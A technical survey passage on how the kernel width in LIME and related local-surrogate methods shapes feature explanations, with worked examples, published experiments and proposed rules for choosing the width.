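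The centre of the neighbourhood lies between the instance and the average of the data, and increasing the width moves it towards the average as well as enlarging the neighbourhood. For example, suppose a feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an applicant's value is 2. With a width of 1, the neighbourhood is centred on 1, and only about 8% of its weight lies above the applicant's value. With the default width for ten features, the centre is at 0.30.

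The shift can change the explanation considerably. By the average-gradient formula derived earlier, a Gaussian neighbourhood with variance 0.5 centred on the instance at 2 gives a slope of 1.65 on the curve $x - 2\sin x$. LIME's neighbourhood at a width of 1 has the same variance but is centred on 1, and gives a slope of 0.16. The applicant would conclude that the feature hardly matters, which is roughly true for someone halfway between her and the average.

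In Garreau and von Luxburg's simplified version of LIME, which keeps the bins, the shift can reduce a feature's coefficient to zero. This happens at the width that puts the neighbourhood's centre in the middle of the instance's bin, because the values outside the bin then balance out. For an instance at 0.5 in a bin from 0 to 0.67, that width is about 0.70. The coefficient has the wrong sign below that width and the right sign above it, even though the black box is linear.

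Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated this with the function $10x_1 - 10x_2$ and eight other features that had no effect. At a width of 1, LIME gave the two active features coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, although they matter equally. At a width of 0.53, it gave the second feature a coefficient of zero. The first feature's coefficient was still clearly nonzero, so the width was not simply too small to produce an explanation. They advise against reading much into the size of a coefficient.

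Garreau and von Luxburg later showed in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that LIME's default does not have this problem for linear models, because it weights samples by matching bins rather than by true distance. A feature can still vanish, but only because of how the bins are chosen.

### Letting the width decide where the variants go

Gaudel and colleagues modify LIME to draw the variants from the neighbourhood that the width describes. For tabular data, their method, s-LIME, draws every variant from a normal distribution centred on the instance, with the width as its standard deviation, and weights all variants equally. As the width shrinks, the variants get closer to the instance and the coefficients approach the gradient, instead of zero as in LIME.

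The first experiment used a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) trained on wine data. With binning turned off, ordinary LIME returned only zeros at a width of 0.1, and increasing the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the ranking of the features. Later experiments compared LIME and s-LIME on images, time series and tabular data, using the width that gave each method its highest average $R^2$.

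| Black box and data | $R^2$, s-LIME | $R^2$, LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Compas | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Small neural network, Compas | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Small neural network, Diabetes | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| RESNET (a deep network), FordA time series | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| VGG16 (a deep network), MNIST images | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Random forest, Compas | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Decision tree, Compas | 0.34 | 0.36 |

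Some of the large gaps may reflect easier neighbourhoods, because s-LIME can shrink its neighbourhood until a smooth model is almost linear within it. A better comparison uses models whose important features are already known. On the Compas logistic regression, s-LIME recovered all of these features on average, while LIME recovered 52%. On the Compas decision tree, s-LIME had no real advantage, recovering 66% compared with LIME's 65%.

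Trees are difficult for s-LIME because a narrow neighbourhood usually contains none of the jumps in their outputs. The coefficients are therefore all zero again, although this time zero is correct. Gaudel and colleagues call such explanations useless and suggest using a larger width or an explanation made of rules. s-LIME also provides no way to choose the width. The best widths for three time series that Gaudel and colleagues explained on RESNET were 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02.

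GLIME offers a more conservative fix. Tan and colleagues prove that drawing variants in proportion to their weights, and then weighting them equally, leaves LIME's objective unchanged as long as the penalty is rescaled to match. In the ten-feature example at a width of 0.5, this would mean picking the applicant's own bin 71% of the time for each feature instead of 25%. All 5,000 variants would then count fully, instead of having a combined weight of 0.14, so a penalty with the old constant would no longer overwhelm them.

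Tan and colleagues prove that this version, GLIME-Binomial, converges exponentially faster than LIME when there is a penalty. It gives the explanation that LIME would give with enough variants, so it removes the noise without changing the neighbourhood. Their wider framework also lets users choose a different neighbourhood, such as a normal distribution centred on the instance.

### Removing words and hiding image regions

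For text, LIME makes variants by deleting words. It first draws the number of distinct words to remove, with every number from one to all of them equally likely, and then picks them at random (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*). If a chosen word occurs several times, LIME deletes every occurrence.

The weight depends only on the share $t$ of distinct words that LIME removes:

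$$\pi = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(1 - \sqrt{1 - t})^2}{2\nu^2}\right).$$

The default width is 0.25, which appears as 25 in the code because the code multiplies the distance by 100. A text that loses half its distinct words has a weight of 0.50, and one that loses 90% of them has a weight of 0.02. The distance doesn't account for meaning, so deleting "not" from a review changes it by the same amount as deleting "the".

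LIME avoids one of its problems with tabular data when it explains text, because many of the variants it generates are close to the original. For a review with 15 distinct words, about one variant in 15 lacks only one word, so a run of 5,000 includes over 300 of them. The choice of width can still reverse an explanation. Mardaoui and Garreau found that the coefficient of the word "came" in one document was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the width, and do not find the default satisfactory.

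Many text models also respond to a word's share of the document, so deleting some words changes the influence of the rest. Mardaoui and Garreau analyse LIME with TF-IDF, a common system that scores each word by its frequency in the document and its rarity elsewhere. The scores are then scaled so that their squares sum to 1. If a document has four words with equal scores, each has a scaled score of 0.50, and deleting two of them raises the other two to 0.71. The words left in a variant with many deletions therefore have different scores from those in the original.

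For images, LIME divides the picture into regions of similar pixels, called superpixels, and keeps or hides each one with equal probability. Close variants are again rare. With 20 regions, the chance that a variant hides at most one is about 2 in 100,000, and LIME generates 1,000 variants by default, according to its documentation. Tan and colleagues found that on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the distance between variants and originals was about 0.7 times the length of the original image's pixel vector. Turning half of a picture black would produce about the same distance.

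They also ran LIME twice on the same image with different random seeds. Even with 16,384 variants, the two explanations had a Jaccard index, a measure of overlap from 0 to 1, of less than 0.4. They attribute the low overlap to the default width of 0.25, which in their formula gives a variant with 10 of 20 regions hidden a weight of about $10^{-70}$. Their formula is based on the number of hidden regions, but LIME's documentation lists cosine distance as the default for images. With cosine distance and the same kernel as for text, the variant would have a weight of 0.50. Their explanation holds when weights are small, but the $10^{-70}$ figure does not describe LIME's defaults.

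Hiding a region also means replacing it, commonly with black, a blurred copy, or the region's average colour. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a 90% probability of showing a dog, and there is only one region to hide. If the probability falls to 20% when the region is black and to 80% when it is blurred, the region's coefficient is 0.7 with black and 0.1 with blurring. Changing the width would alter neither figure, because there are only two images to compare. The replacement affects how far LIME's samples are from the original, but LIME's weights don't reflect this because they depend only on how many regions are hidden.

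Tan and colleagues describe LIME's variants as the corners of a box, with the original image at one corner and the fully replaced image at the opposite one. LIME never samples on the other side of the original, so when the replacement is black, no variant makes a region brighter. The explanation therefore covers only part of the original's surroundings, and the replacement value determines which part.

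For images, Gaudel and colleagues' s-LIME creates variants inside this box by fading regions part of the way to black. At a width of 0.1, no region fades by more than 10%, so the variants stay close to the original, although fading can only make them darker. The method has no equivalent for text, because a word cannot be partly removed.

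## What happens to explanations when the width is varied

Several researchers have held a model and an instance fixed and changed only the width. The coefficients usually change, but not always because the model behaves differently over different ranges. Sampling error and the penalty in the fit can also change them.

If explanations at two widths differ because of the model itself, repeated runs at one width agree with each other but not with runs at the other width, and adding variants does not close the gap. If the cause is sampling error, runs at the same width also disagree, and adding variants brings them together. A penalty can also cause a difference, because it shrinks coefficients at small widths, as the last section described. Every run shrinks them in the same way, so repeating the run cannot reveal this, but refitting without the penalty can.

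A ridge penalty on a single coefficient divides it by a number greater than one, which makes it smaller but cannot reverse its sign. The same is roughly true with several features if they vary independently across the variants, as they do in LIME. A change of sign therefore probably comes from the model or from sampling error, but the penalty alone may explain a smaller coefficient.

### Sign changes in the German credit data

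Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, tested LIME on the German credit dataset, which has 1,000 cases and 20 features. They trained a random forest on 80% of the cases and explained its predictions for the other 200 using two widths: the median distance between pairs of cases, and half that distance. Between the two widths, 20% of the coefficients changed sign. They conclude that a slight change in width can greatly change an explanation. They add that nobody knows the true local importance of a feature in real data, so there is no definite way to choose the width.

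The result is weak evidence that the forest behaves differently at the two ranges, because the test has no repeat run at the same width. The two neighbourhoods may also have been almost identical. If Amoukou and Brunel standardised the features, two random cases would typically be about 6.3 apart (the square root of 2 × 20). The widths would then be about 6.3 and 3.2, the smaller one close to LIME's default of 3.4. With four bins per feature, halving the width would raise the weighted share of variants that match on a given feature only from 25.2% to 26.0%. Without bins, the neighbourhood's spread would fall from 0.99 to 0.95 standard deviations.

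Sampling error could easily reverse the signs of a fifth of the coefficients, while the differences between such similar neighbourhoods seem unlikely to. If 40% of the coefficients were so close to zero that each run gave them a random sign, about half of those, or a fifth of the total, would differ in sign between any two runs. The penalty is an unlikely cause, because 5,000 variants at a width of 3.2 would have a total weight of about 2,400, compared with a penalty constant of 1.

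Another result in the same appendix suggests that sampling error was present. Amoukou and Brunel ran LIME on an artificial function and found nonzero coefficients for two features, $X_1$ and $X_3$. They present this as LIME assigning importance to a feature that the function does not use locally, but with the parameters they give, the function multiplies both features by zero everywhere. LIME's coefficient for a feature that the model ignores tends to zero as the number of variants grows, so the nonzero coefficients must come from sampling error.

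Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, tested a different setting and included a control that the German credit test lacks. Patel trained a random forest on US census data, froze it, and rounded people's ages to the midpoints of 3, 5 or 10 bins before the forest received them. He compared LIME's explanations for 120 people with and without the rounding. As the control, he reran LIME without rounding, using new random seeds, to measure the noise floor, which is the change that repetition alone produces. The age coefficient moved by more than the noise floor in only two of the six conditions. Rerunning LIME changed the ranking of the features more than the rounding did.

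Patel also used the same random variants with and without rounding, so that chance differences between samples largely cancelled. A width test can do the same, because default LIME draws its variants without reference to the width. The analyst can query the model once, fit the same variants at both widths, and repeat the comparison with new seeds. Patel cautions that the noise floor comes from comparing different seeds, while the main comparison uses shared seeds, so a change below the floor may still be real.

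### Simulations with a known answer

In *LIME and Neighborhood*, a chapter from LMU Munich, Kopper simulated data with known true slopes and varied the width for selected instances. Kopper turned off LIME's bins, so the coefficients are slopes. Two of the black boxes were MARS models, which join straight segments and can reproduce a slope that changes abruptly.

| Black box | True slope at the instance | Widths that recovered it | Larger widths |
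|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, three features | 4, −3 and 5, the same everywhere | All except very small ones | No change |
| MARS, one feature's slope changes once | 5 or 0 | About 0.1 to 0.7 | Slope approaches the average, 2.5 |
| MARS, one feature's slope changes twice | −4, 3 or −3 | A narrower interval | Slope approaches a single average |
| Random forest, wavy curve | About −4.5 | About 0.05 to 0.1 | Slope of 0.64 at a width of 2 |

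The wavy curve gives the clearest reversal, from −4.5 to +0.64. Kopper averaged many runs at each width, so sampling error largely cancels, and a penalty could not have produced this change. The change therefore comes from the neighbourhood, though the neighbourhood's drift towards the average of the data may have contributed as well as its size.

Width should matter least for the linear regression, since its slopes are the same in every neighbourhood. Kopper found that almost any width gave coefficients close to the true ones, and concluded that the width is not critical for linear models. But very small widths still failed. The surrogate learns from the black box's outputs, which contain no noise when the black box is a linear regression, so the failure can't be the overfitting to noise that Kopper had expected from small widths. The outputs lie exactly on a plane, so an unpenalised fit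 needs only four suitable variants to recover all three slopes. Neither the model nor the choice of variants can explain the failure, which leaves the penalty or rounding error. A linear black box is therefore a good test for shrinkage, and an analyst could confirm the cause by setting the penalty to zero.

For the MARS model whose slope changes once, Kopper fitted 100 surrogates at each width and plotted the spread of their coefficients. Below a width of about 0.1, the coefficients varied greatly from run to run. At larger widths they were steadier, but above about 0.7 they moved away from the true local slope. Repeating the fit at each width separates sampling error, which dominates at small widths, from a real difference in the model's behaviour, which dominates at large widths. The average-gradient formula also predicts the value of 2.5 found at large widths, because the slope is 5 for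 half the data and 0 for the other half.

The limit near 0.1 is plausible because LIME generates few variants close to the instance. With three standardised features and an instance at the average, the weights of 5,000 variants add up to about 940 at a width of 0.7 but only 5 at a width of 0.1. At 0.1, a fit with three slopes and an intercept therefore depends on a handful of points.

When the slope changes twice, a wide neighbourhood gives nearly the same coefficient to every instance. The true slopes are −4, 3 and −3, so any such coefficient has the wrong sign for some instances.

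In *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations*, Bladen, Cutler and colleagues (2024) tested LIME on a simulation in which one feature matters only for some instances. They drew three features uniformly between −1 and 1 and set the outcome to 1 if the first two were both above −1/3, and to 0 otherwise. If the second feature is below −1/3, changing the first doesn't affect the outcome, so the first feature's coefficient should be zero. They trained a random forest on 400 cases and ran LIME with widths of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.6 and 3.2 times the median distance between cases.

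The smaller widths recovered this pattern more clearly because a very wide fit averages over the second feature. That feature is above −1/3 in two-thirds of cases, so the wide fit gives the first feature about two-thirds of its full effect for everyone, including the people for whom it has no effect. Bladen and colleagues show the result as a plot and do not count changes in sign or rank.

This is consistent with Kopper's failures at small widths, because the smallest width that Bladen and colleagues tried is about half of one feature's standard deviation, well above 0.1. They also caution that the width has to be tuned by hand, and that there is no widely accepted criterion for choosing it when the true structure is unknown.

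### Bicycle rentals

Kopper also tested LIME on real data, using a random forest that predicts daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. The widths ran from almost 0 to 20. Kopper limited each explanation to three features, repeated it many times at every width, and recorded how often each feature appeared. A feature is stable if it appears in nearly every run or almost none, while the selection of one that appears in about half the runs depends on the random seed.

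At large widths, temperature and humidity were always among the three, joined by either wind speed or the season. Some days had a different explanation at smaller widths that was also stable:

- For one day, the selected features between widths of about 0.5 and 1 were temperature, wind speed and the weather situation. At large widths, humidity replaced the weather situation.
- For another, the local features were temperature, wind speed and season, and humidity replaced wind speed at large widths.

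These selections were stable across runs, so they are better evidence of a real difference than the German credit result, but they cover only two days. For other days, Kopper found no stable local explanation. The selection was erratic at small widths, and as the width grew it changed directly to the same features as the wide fit. Kopper concluded that the only truly stable explanations were essentially global.

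That conclusion applies to LIME's sampling as much as to the forest. Kopper blames drawing variants from the whole data range and recommends sampling locally instead. The other days may have stable local explanations that LIME cannot find.

### When error falls as the neighbourhood shrinks

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, measured the quality of explanations at different neighbourhood sizes. They converted every feature to yes/no indicators and created variants by flipping each indicator with a fixed probability, set by a parameter $\sigma$. A larger $\sigma$ makes the neighbourhood more local, unlike a larger width. At $\sigma = 0$ each indicator flips half the time, and at 1.75, the largest value they tried, it flips about 15% of the time.

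The test used neural networks trained on four datasets, with ten instances from each, and 5,000 variants and at most five nonzero coefficients per explanation. Koriche and colleagues score an explanation by taking the variants to which the surrogate gives the same value as the instance, and measuring how far the black box's outputs for them differ from its output for the instance. For a yes/no decision, this relevance error is the share of those variants that receive the opposite decision from the black box.

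As the neighbourhood narrowed, the error fell by a factor of about three on the Adult census data and about 1.7 on two datasets with numerical outcomes. It did not fall steadily on COMPAS, a criminal justice dataset. Koriche and colleagues suggest that the COMPAS network has little local structure to capture, because it had by far the highest prediction error of the networks in their study.

This explanation is doubtful. Prediction error measures how well a network matches real outcomes, and an inaccurate network can still be simple to describe. At $\sigma = 1$, the exact version of their method had an average relevance error of 0.070 on COMPAS, compared with 0.094 on Adult, so it described the COMPAS network at least as well. The standard deviation across the ten COMPAS instances was 0.130, so one or two of them could determine the shape of the curve.

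The improvement on the other datasets is partly automatic, because the network gives most near-copies of the instance a similar output regardless of the explanation. Koriche and colleagues do not count changes in sign or rank, so the test does not show whether the explanations changed.

Their design controls for other causes of change better than most. The surrogate uses a fixed limit on the number of coefficients instead of a ridge penalty, so small neighbourhoods do not shrink the coefficients towards zero. They also tested from 100 to 100,000 variants at $\sigma = 1$. The error of their own methods stopped falling at 1,000 variants on two datasets and at 5,000 on the other two, so the remaining error came from describing the network with five coefficients. Sampling error could still matter in the most local neighbourhoods, where each indicator rarely flips. A formula in their proof for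 the faster of their two algorithms implies that $\sigma = 1.75$ requires about 2.4 times as many variants as $\sigma = 1$.

*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) also measures error, comparing LIME with two alternatives, LEMON and HF-LIME, at widths of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 1 and 4 and at LIME's default. HF-LIME had the lowest error at every width, 64.8% below LIME's on average. These errors don't show whether the coefficients agree from one width to the next.

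### Removing parts of a prompt

Local surrogates can also explain the output of a language model. *ContextCite* (2024) introduced a way to trace a response to parts of the text the model received. According to *SelfCite* (2025), ContextCite divides this text into sources, such as sentences, removes random subsets of them, and records how likely the model is to generate the original response each time. It then fits a linear surrogate to the results using LASSO, a penalty that sets many coefficients to exactly zero.

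The share of sources removed plays the same role here as the width in LIME. A brief search found no published test of whether the ranking of the sources depends on this share. The closest evidence comes from Mardaoui and Garreau's study of LIME on text, where the coefficient of the word "came" changed sign with the width.

A small calculation shows how the ranking could change. Suppose sentences A and B both state the answer to a question, and either is enough to raise the response's score by 4 points. Sentence C gives a hint worth 1.5 points. If each sentence has a probability $r$ of removal, the coefficients without a penalty are

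$$\beta_A = \beta_B = 4r, \qquad \beta_C = 1.5.$$

Removing A matters only when B is also missing, which happens with probability $r$. At $r = 0.1$, A and B each have a coefficient of 0.4 and C ranks first. At $r = 0.5$, they each have a coefficient of 2 and C ranks last. The order changes at $r = 0.375$.

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) uses the narrowest range, estimating the effect of removing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It warns that surrogates can fail when parts of the text interact. In the example, removing one sentence at a time would give A and B no importance, although they are the only sentences that contain the answer. That result is useful for shortening the prompt by one sentence, but it would mislead someone who wants to know where the answer came from.

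A test would also have to account for the LASSO penalty. When few sources are missing from each variant, each source varies less, so the same penalty can set more coefficients to zero, and that alone can change the ranking. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing arbitrary sets of sources. Calculating this separately for small and large sets would show whether coefficients fitted with one share of sources removed still predict the effects of removing a different share.

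## Rules for choosing the width

Several researchers have proposed rules that choose the width automatically or make the choice matter less. A rule needs something measurable to optimise, such as how well the line fits or how little it varies between runs. That measure determines which range the explanation describes.

### The widest neighbourhood that still fits

*OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) balances fit against stability. It measures fit by $R^2$ and stability by the Coefficients Stability Index (CSI), which is high when the confidence intervals for the same coefficient overlap across repeated runs of LIME.

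Their example uses the curve $Y = X \sin X + 10$ between 0 and 10, whose waves get taller from left to right. They fitted a polynomial of degree 5 to 20 random points from the curve and treated the polynomial as the black box. As they increased LIME's width, $R^2$ fell and the CSI rose for all 20 points. If both trends hold, the widest neighbourhood that reaches a given $R^2$ is also the most stable of those that reach it.

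OptiLIME looks for this neighbourhood in three steps:

1. The analyst sets a target $R^2$, such as 0.9.
2. The software runs LIME at some random widths (20 in the example), and then at more widths (40) that the earlier results suggest are promising.
3. It returns the width with the highest score, where the score is $R^2_{\text{target}} - |R^2 - R^2_{\text{target}}|$. This is the width whose fit comes closest to the target from either side.

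In the example, the search gave a width of about 0.3. Visani and colleagues also recommend dropping the ridge penalty, which distorts the fit when the width is small.

Visani and colleagues then explained a model that predicts the risk of death over twenty years from 79 clinical features. They picked two people at random, aged 65 and 49, and set the target fit to 0.9. One more year of age raised the predicted risk by 3.56 points for the older person and 0.79 for the younger. The searches took 123 and 147 seconds on a laptop. Visani and colleagues attribute the difference in risk to the two people's characteristics, but OptiLIME had also given the younger person a narrower neighbourhood, so some of the difference may come from the width. The younger person's explanation was also less stable. The test shows that OptiLIME can reach a target fit, but not whether the coefficients are correct,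 because there is no known answer to check them against.

A fixed target can produce very different ranges for similar instances. For example, on the exact curve $x \sin x + 10$ with Gaussian weights, a line fitted at $x = 3$, where the curve falls steadily, reaches an $R^2$ of 0.9 when the weights have a standard deviation of about 0.6. At $x = 2$, close to a peak, the standard deviation has to be about 0.014, over 40 times smaller. These figures are calculated from the curve, not taken from the experiment. The person at $x = 2$ would get an explanation that covers almost nobody else, only because the model bends there.

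The method can also fail to identify a single width, because $R^2$ does not always decrease as the neighbourhood widens. On the earlier curve $x - 2\sin x$, with the instance at zero, $R^2$ equals 0.9 at a standard deviation of about 0.58, where the fitted line has a slope of −0.69, and again at about 4.24, where the slope is +1.00. Both widths get the maximum score, so the search could return either explanation. Choosing the widest neighbourhood that reaches 0.9 doesn't help, because every width above 4.24 reaches it and so there is no widest one.

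### Tuning without a target

Porcari, Breschi and Formentin, in *AutoLIME and PWA-LIME*, presented at a control engineering conference in December 2025, object that a fixed target is too rigid. Their method, AutoLIME, chooses the trade-off itself by optimising at two levels. The inner level is the usual weighted fit at a given width. The outer level compares the fitted lines from different widths and keeps the one with the lowest value of

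$$\sum_i H_\delta(\tilde\varepsilon_i), \qquad H_\delta(e) = \begin{cases} \tfrac12 e^2 & |e| \le \delta \\ \delta\,(|e| - \tfrac12\delta) & |e| > \delta. \end{cases}$$

Each $\tilde\varepsilon_i$ is the line's error on one variant, divided by the typical size of the errors at that width. The Huber loss $H_\delta$ grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones, so a few outliers cannot dominate the sum.

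The division has a consequence that is easy to miss. It fixes the total of the squared errors, so a line whose errors are all half as large gets the same score. For a black box with one output and $N$ variants, the sum reduces to

$$\frac{N}{2} - \frac12 \sum_{|\tilde\varepsilon_i| > \delta} (|\tilde\varepsilon_i| - \delta)^2.$$

AutoLIME favours a line that fits most variants closely and misses the rest by a lot. Porcari and colleagues intend roughly this, since they want to penalise how often errors occur rather than how large they are. But the outer sum counts every variant equally, even distant ones, so the chosen width depends on how far out the analyst drew the variants.

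Porcari and colleagues tested AutoLIME on a neural network that simulates a motor-driven disk with an off-centre weight. A larger value of their width parameter, $\kappa$, means a narrower neighbourhood. AutoLIME set $\kappa$ to 0.256 at an angle where the network is almost linear and to 3.377 at an angle where it bends sharply. They take this as evidence that the method adapts to the model.

They had also spread the variants twice as widely in the second case, and $\kappa$ is relative to that spread. If the kernel uses the covariance of the variants, as they define it, the weighted neighbourhoods have nearly equal standard deviations of 0.41 and 0.36 radians, so most of the 13-fold difference in $\kappa$ only compensates for the difference in sampling. They call their results preliminary. A better test would keep the sampling fixed and change only the angle.

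### Moving the neighbourhood to the decision boundary

Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) argue in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* that adjusting the width is not enough, because the neighbourhood may be in the wrong place. They focus on yes/no decisions, where the features that matter are those that could change the outcome. They draw their variants around the nearest point where the decision flips, whereas s-LIME and GLIME can draw theirs around the instance.

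Local Surrogate generates inputs in growing spheres around the instance until the black box gives one of these inputs the opposite decision. It then samples uniformly from a ball around that input and fits the surrogate to the black box's decisions there.

This can help with models whose scores jump, such as the earlier one that adds 10 points once income reaches £35,000. A narrow fit around the applicant on £30,000 misses the threshold, but Local Surrogate would find it, because crossing it raises her score from 52 to 62 and gets her the loan.

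Laugel and colleagues tested the method on half-moons (an artificial dataset with two interlocking crescents) and four public datasets, with random forests as the black boxes. They measured local fidelity by drawing new inputs from a small ball around each instance and comparing the surrogate's output with the forest's decisions. The scores are AUC values, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

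| Data | LIME, default width | LIME, reduced width | Local Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Laugel and colleagues report a gain of 0.08 to 0.18 over LIME at both the default and the reduced width, but those figures match only the comparison with the default. Over LIME with the reduced width, the gain ranges from 0.01 on half-moons, which is practically a tie, to 0.15 on the credit and tennis data. They say they optimised the reduced width for performance, but on the tennis data it scored below the default, so a more careful search might have narrowed the gap. Even so, the advantage on the four public datasets is large enough that moving the neighbourhood probably helps.

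The AUC is undefined when every input in the test ball receives the same decision, so the scores are most informative about instances close to a boundary. Laugel and colleagues acknowledge that a test radius can be too small to reach the boundary. They also set the sampling ball's radius by hand, at 0.3, so the user still has to choose a range.

*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) developed the idea further. It adds noise to the instance, pushes each noisy copy just across the boundary, and then pushes it just back again. The resulting pairs closely bracket the boundary, and the surrogate is a classifier fitted to them. In tests on 18 neural networks, ABLE had the highest fidelity on 16 and the best stability on 12. These counts somewhat overstate its advantage, because the tests included four versions of ABLE for each network. The user must also choose the noise's maximum radius, $r$,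 which determines how much of the boundary the pairs cover.

### Making the width matter less

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, leave the width to the user and try to make the coefficients less sensitive to it. They combine LIME's estimate with a prior, which is an estimate of the coefficients from some other source. For one standardised feature and $n$ variants of equal weight $w$, the reported coefficient is

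$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \alpha w n}\,\mu_0 + \frac{\alpha w n}{\lambda + \alpha w n}\,\beta,$$

where $\mu_0$ is the prior estimate, $\beta$ is the estimate from the variants, $\lambda$ is the confidence in the prior, and $\alpha$ is the precision of the black box's outputs around the line. With $\lambda = 20$, $\alpha = 1$ and 1,000 variants, the prior contributes 4% of the coefficient if each variant has a weight of 0.5, but 67% if each has a weight of 0.01. A narrow neighbourhood therefore leans heavily on the prior, where ordinary LIME's penalty would shrink the coefficient towards zero.

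To measure robustness, Zhao and colleagues draw 5,000 random pairs of widths, $L_1$ and $L_2$, and compute

$$R = \operatorname{median}\, \frac{\lVert h(L_1) - h(L_2) \rVert}{|L_1 - L_2|},$$

where $h(L)$ is the vector of coefficients at width $L$. A lower $R$ means that the explanation changes less with the width. They used 1,000 variants per explanation to limit sampling error. BayLIME with an informative prior had a clearly lower $R$ than LIME, while BayLIME without one was about as sensitive as LIME. They show these results as box plots and give no figures in the text.

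A low $R$ does not show that an explanation is better, because a method that ignored the black box and always returned the prior would score a perfect zero. On the curve $x - 2\sin x$, the slope is −0.76 at a standard deviation of 0.5 and +0.98 at 3. If a prior of +1 is given half the weight, the two explanations become +0.12 and +0.99. This halves the gap between them, but the narrow explanation now has the wrong sign for its neighbourhood.

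Zhao and colleagues accept that a bad prior could make explanations "consistently and robustly bad", but argue that a prior is evidence and that discarding evidence without good reason would be unwise. This is fair when the prior comes from an independent source, such as a tool that detects tampering with a model. In the robustness test, though, their prior was an average of earlier LIME explanations of similar instances. Those explanations had a width of their own, so the prior already depended partly on a choice of width.

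Newer methods reduce the noise by choosing variants more carefully. Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, select variants that are expected to tell the surrogate most about its coefficients. From a pool of 1,000 candidates, their method, EAGLE, repeatedly picks those with the highest

$$\pi(z)\; z^{\top} V z,$$

where $\pi(z)$ is the candidate's weight and $V$ describes the remaining uncertainty about the coefficients. It favours nearby variants that vary in directions the earlier ones have not covered well.

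Repeated runs of EAGLE agreed with each other more than repeated runs of LIME did on all six datasets, although other methods did better on COMPAS and ImageNet. On German credit data, the overlap between the top five features in different runs was 0.78 for EAGLE and 0.65 for LIME. EAGLE also needed 310 to 390 queries to reduce the uncertainty as much as BayesLIME, a related method, did with 500.

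EAGLE doesn't help to choose a width, because Chugh and colleagues kept LIME's default. Its formula for selecting inputs also doesn't include the black box's outputs. Given the same starting variants and candidates, EAGLE would select the same inputs whether the model was linear or sharply curved, so it can't detect when a line describes the model poorly.

### Is there a best width to find?

Tuning the width makes sense if one width is correct and the only difficulty is finding it. *Green LIME* (2025), a paper on more efficient sampling, takes a view close to this. It recommends a small width for a highly non-linear model, but says a reasonable width is difficult, "if not impossible", to specify when the shape of the model is unclear. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME variants, says that OptiLIME determines the optimal width.

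A best width exists when researchers fix the right answer in advance. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) tunes LIME's width on images for which the correct regions are known. Over 200 trials, it searches for the width that brings the explanation closest to a mask of those regions. A bank has no such mask for a loan decision, and to draw one it would have to decide what the explanation should describe.

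A falling line and a rising line can both fit the curve $x - 2\sin x$ well, depending on the neighbourhood, so even an analyst who knew the formula would have to decide which neighbourhood to summarise.

The width a tuning rule selects depends on both its criterion and the surrogate. A fit criterion favours ranges over which the model happens to be simple, as at $x = 3$ on the sine curve. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) replaces the line with a small decision tree whose splits are gradual. Because this tree can bend, it may reach an $R^2$ of 0.9 over a range where a line cannot, so the same target would select a different neighbourhood.

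The fit can also stay the same while the explanation changes. In Patel's experiment with rounded ages, the median $R^2$ stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 in every condition, including one in which the age coefficient changed by more than the noise floor. Anyone using a rule based only on the median fit would have missed that change.

Wider neighbourhoods give more stable explanations. *The metric-aware kernel-width choice for LIME* (Barrera-Vicent, Paluzo-Hidalgo and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2023) compared widths for two distance measures on breast cancer data with 30 features. LIME's default width, $0.75\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ features, gave a CSI of 99.39 with Euclidean distance but only 9.48 with Manhattan distance, which here counts the features on which a variant differs. Increasing the width to $0.75n$ for Manhattan distance raised the CSI to 99.35.

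The weights may explain this. With four bins, a typical variant differs on about 22 or 23 of the 30 features. Barrera-Vicent and colleagues' formula gives it a weight of about 0.26 in the first case, $10^{-13}$ in the second and 0.37 in the third. The two stable settings are the ones that give distant variants a lot of weight. Stability would be a poor reason to choose them for a question about patients who closely resemble this one.

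A boundary criterion suits questions about changing the outcome but is less suited to others. If an applicant with a score of 85 asks what counted most in her favour, Local Surrogate would describe the model around a score of 60, among people the bank nearly refused.

### The case for a fixed rule

A defender of automatic rules could accept all of this and still prefer a rule to none. A bank that can choose the width separately for each refusal can try several and send the applicant the least embarrassing explanation. If the bank has to publish its rule in advance, it loses that freedom, and an auditor can rerun the method to check that the bank followed the rule. The rule can do this even if the width it picks is somewhat arbitrary.

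This is a good argument for publishing a rule, but it gives little help in choosing one. The bank could still try several rules on past cases and publish the most convenient. The rule also has to specify both the target and the random seed, because OptiLIME's search is random and an auditor would need both to reproduce a result exactly.

Using the same rule for everyone can also mean either a fixed formula for the width or a fixed target for $R^2$. The formula gives all applicants the same range, but the line will fit badly for some of them. With a fixed target, the fit is similar for all applicants but the ranges differ, so their coefficients are hard to compare.

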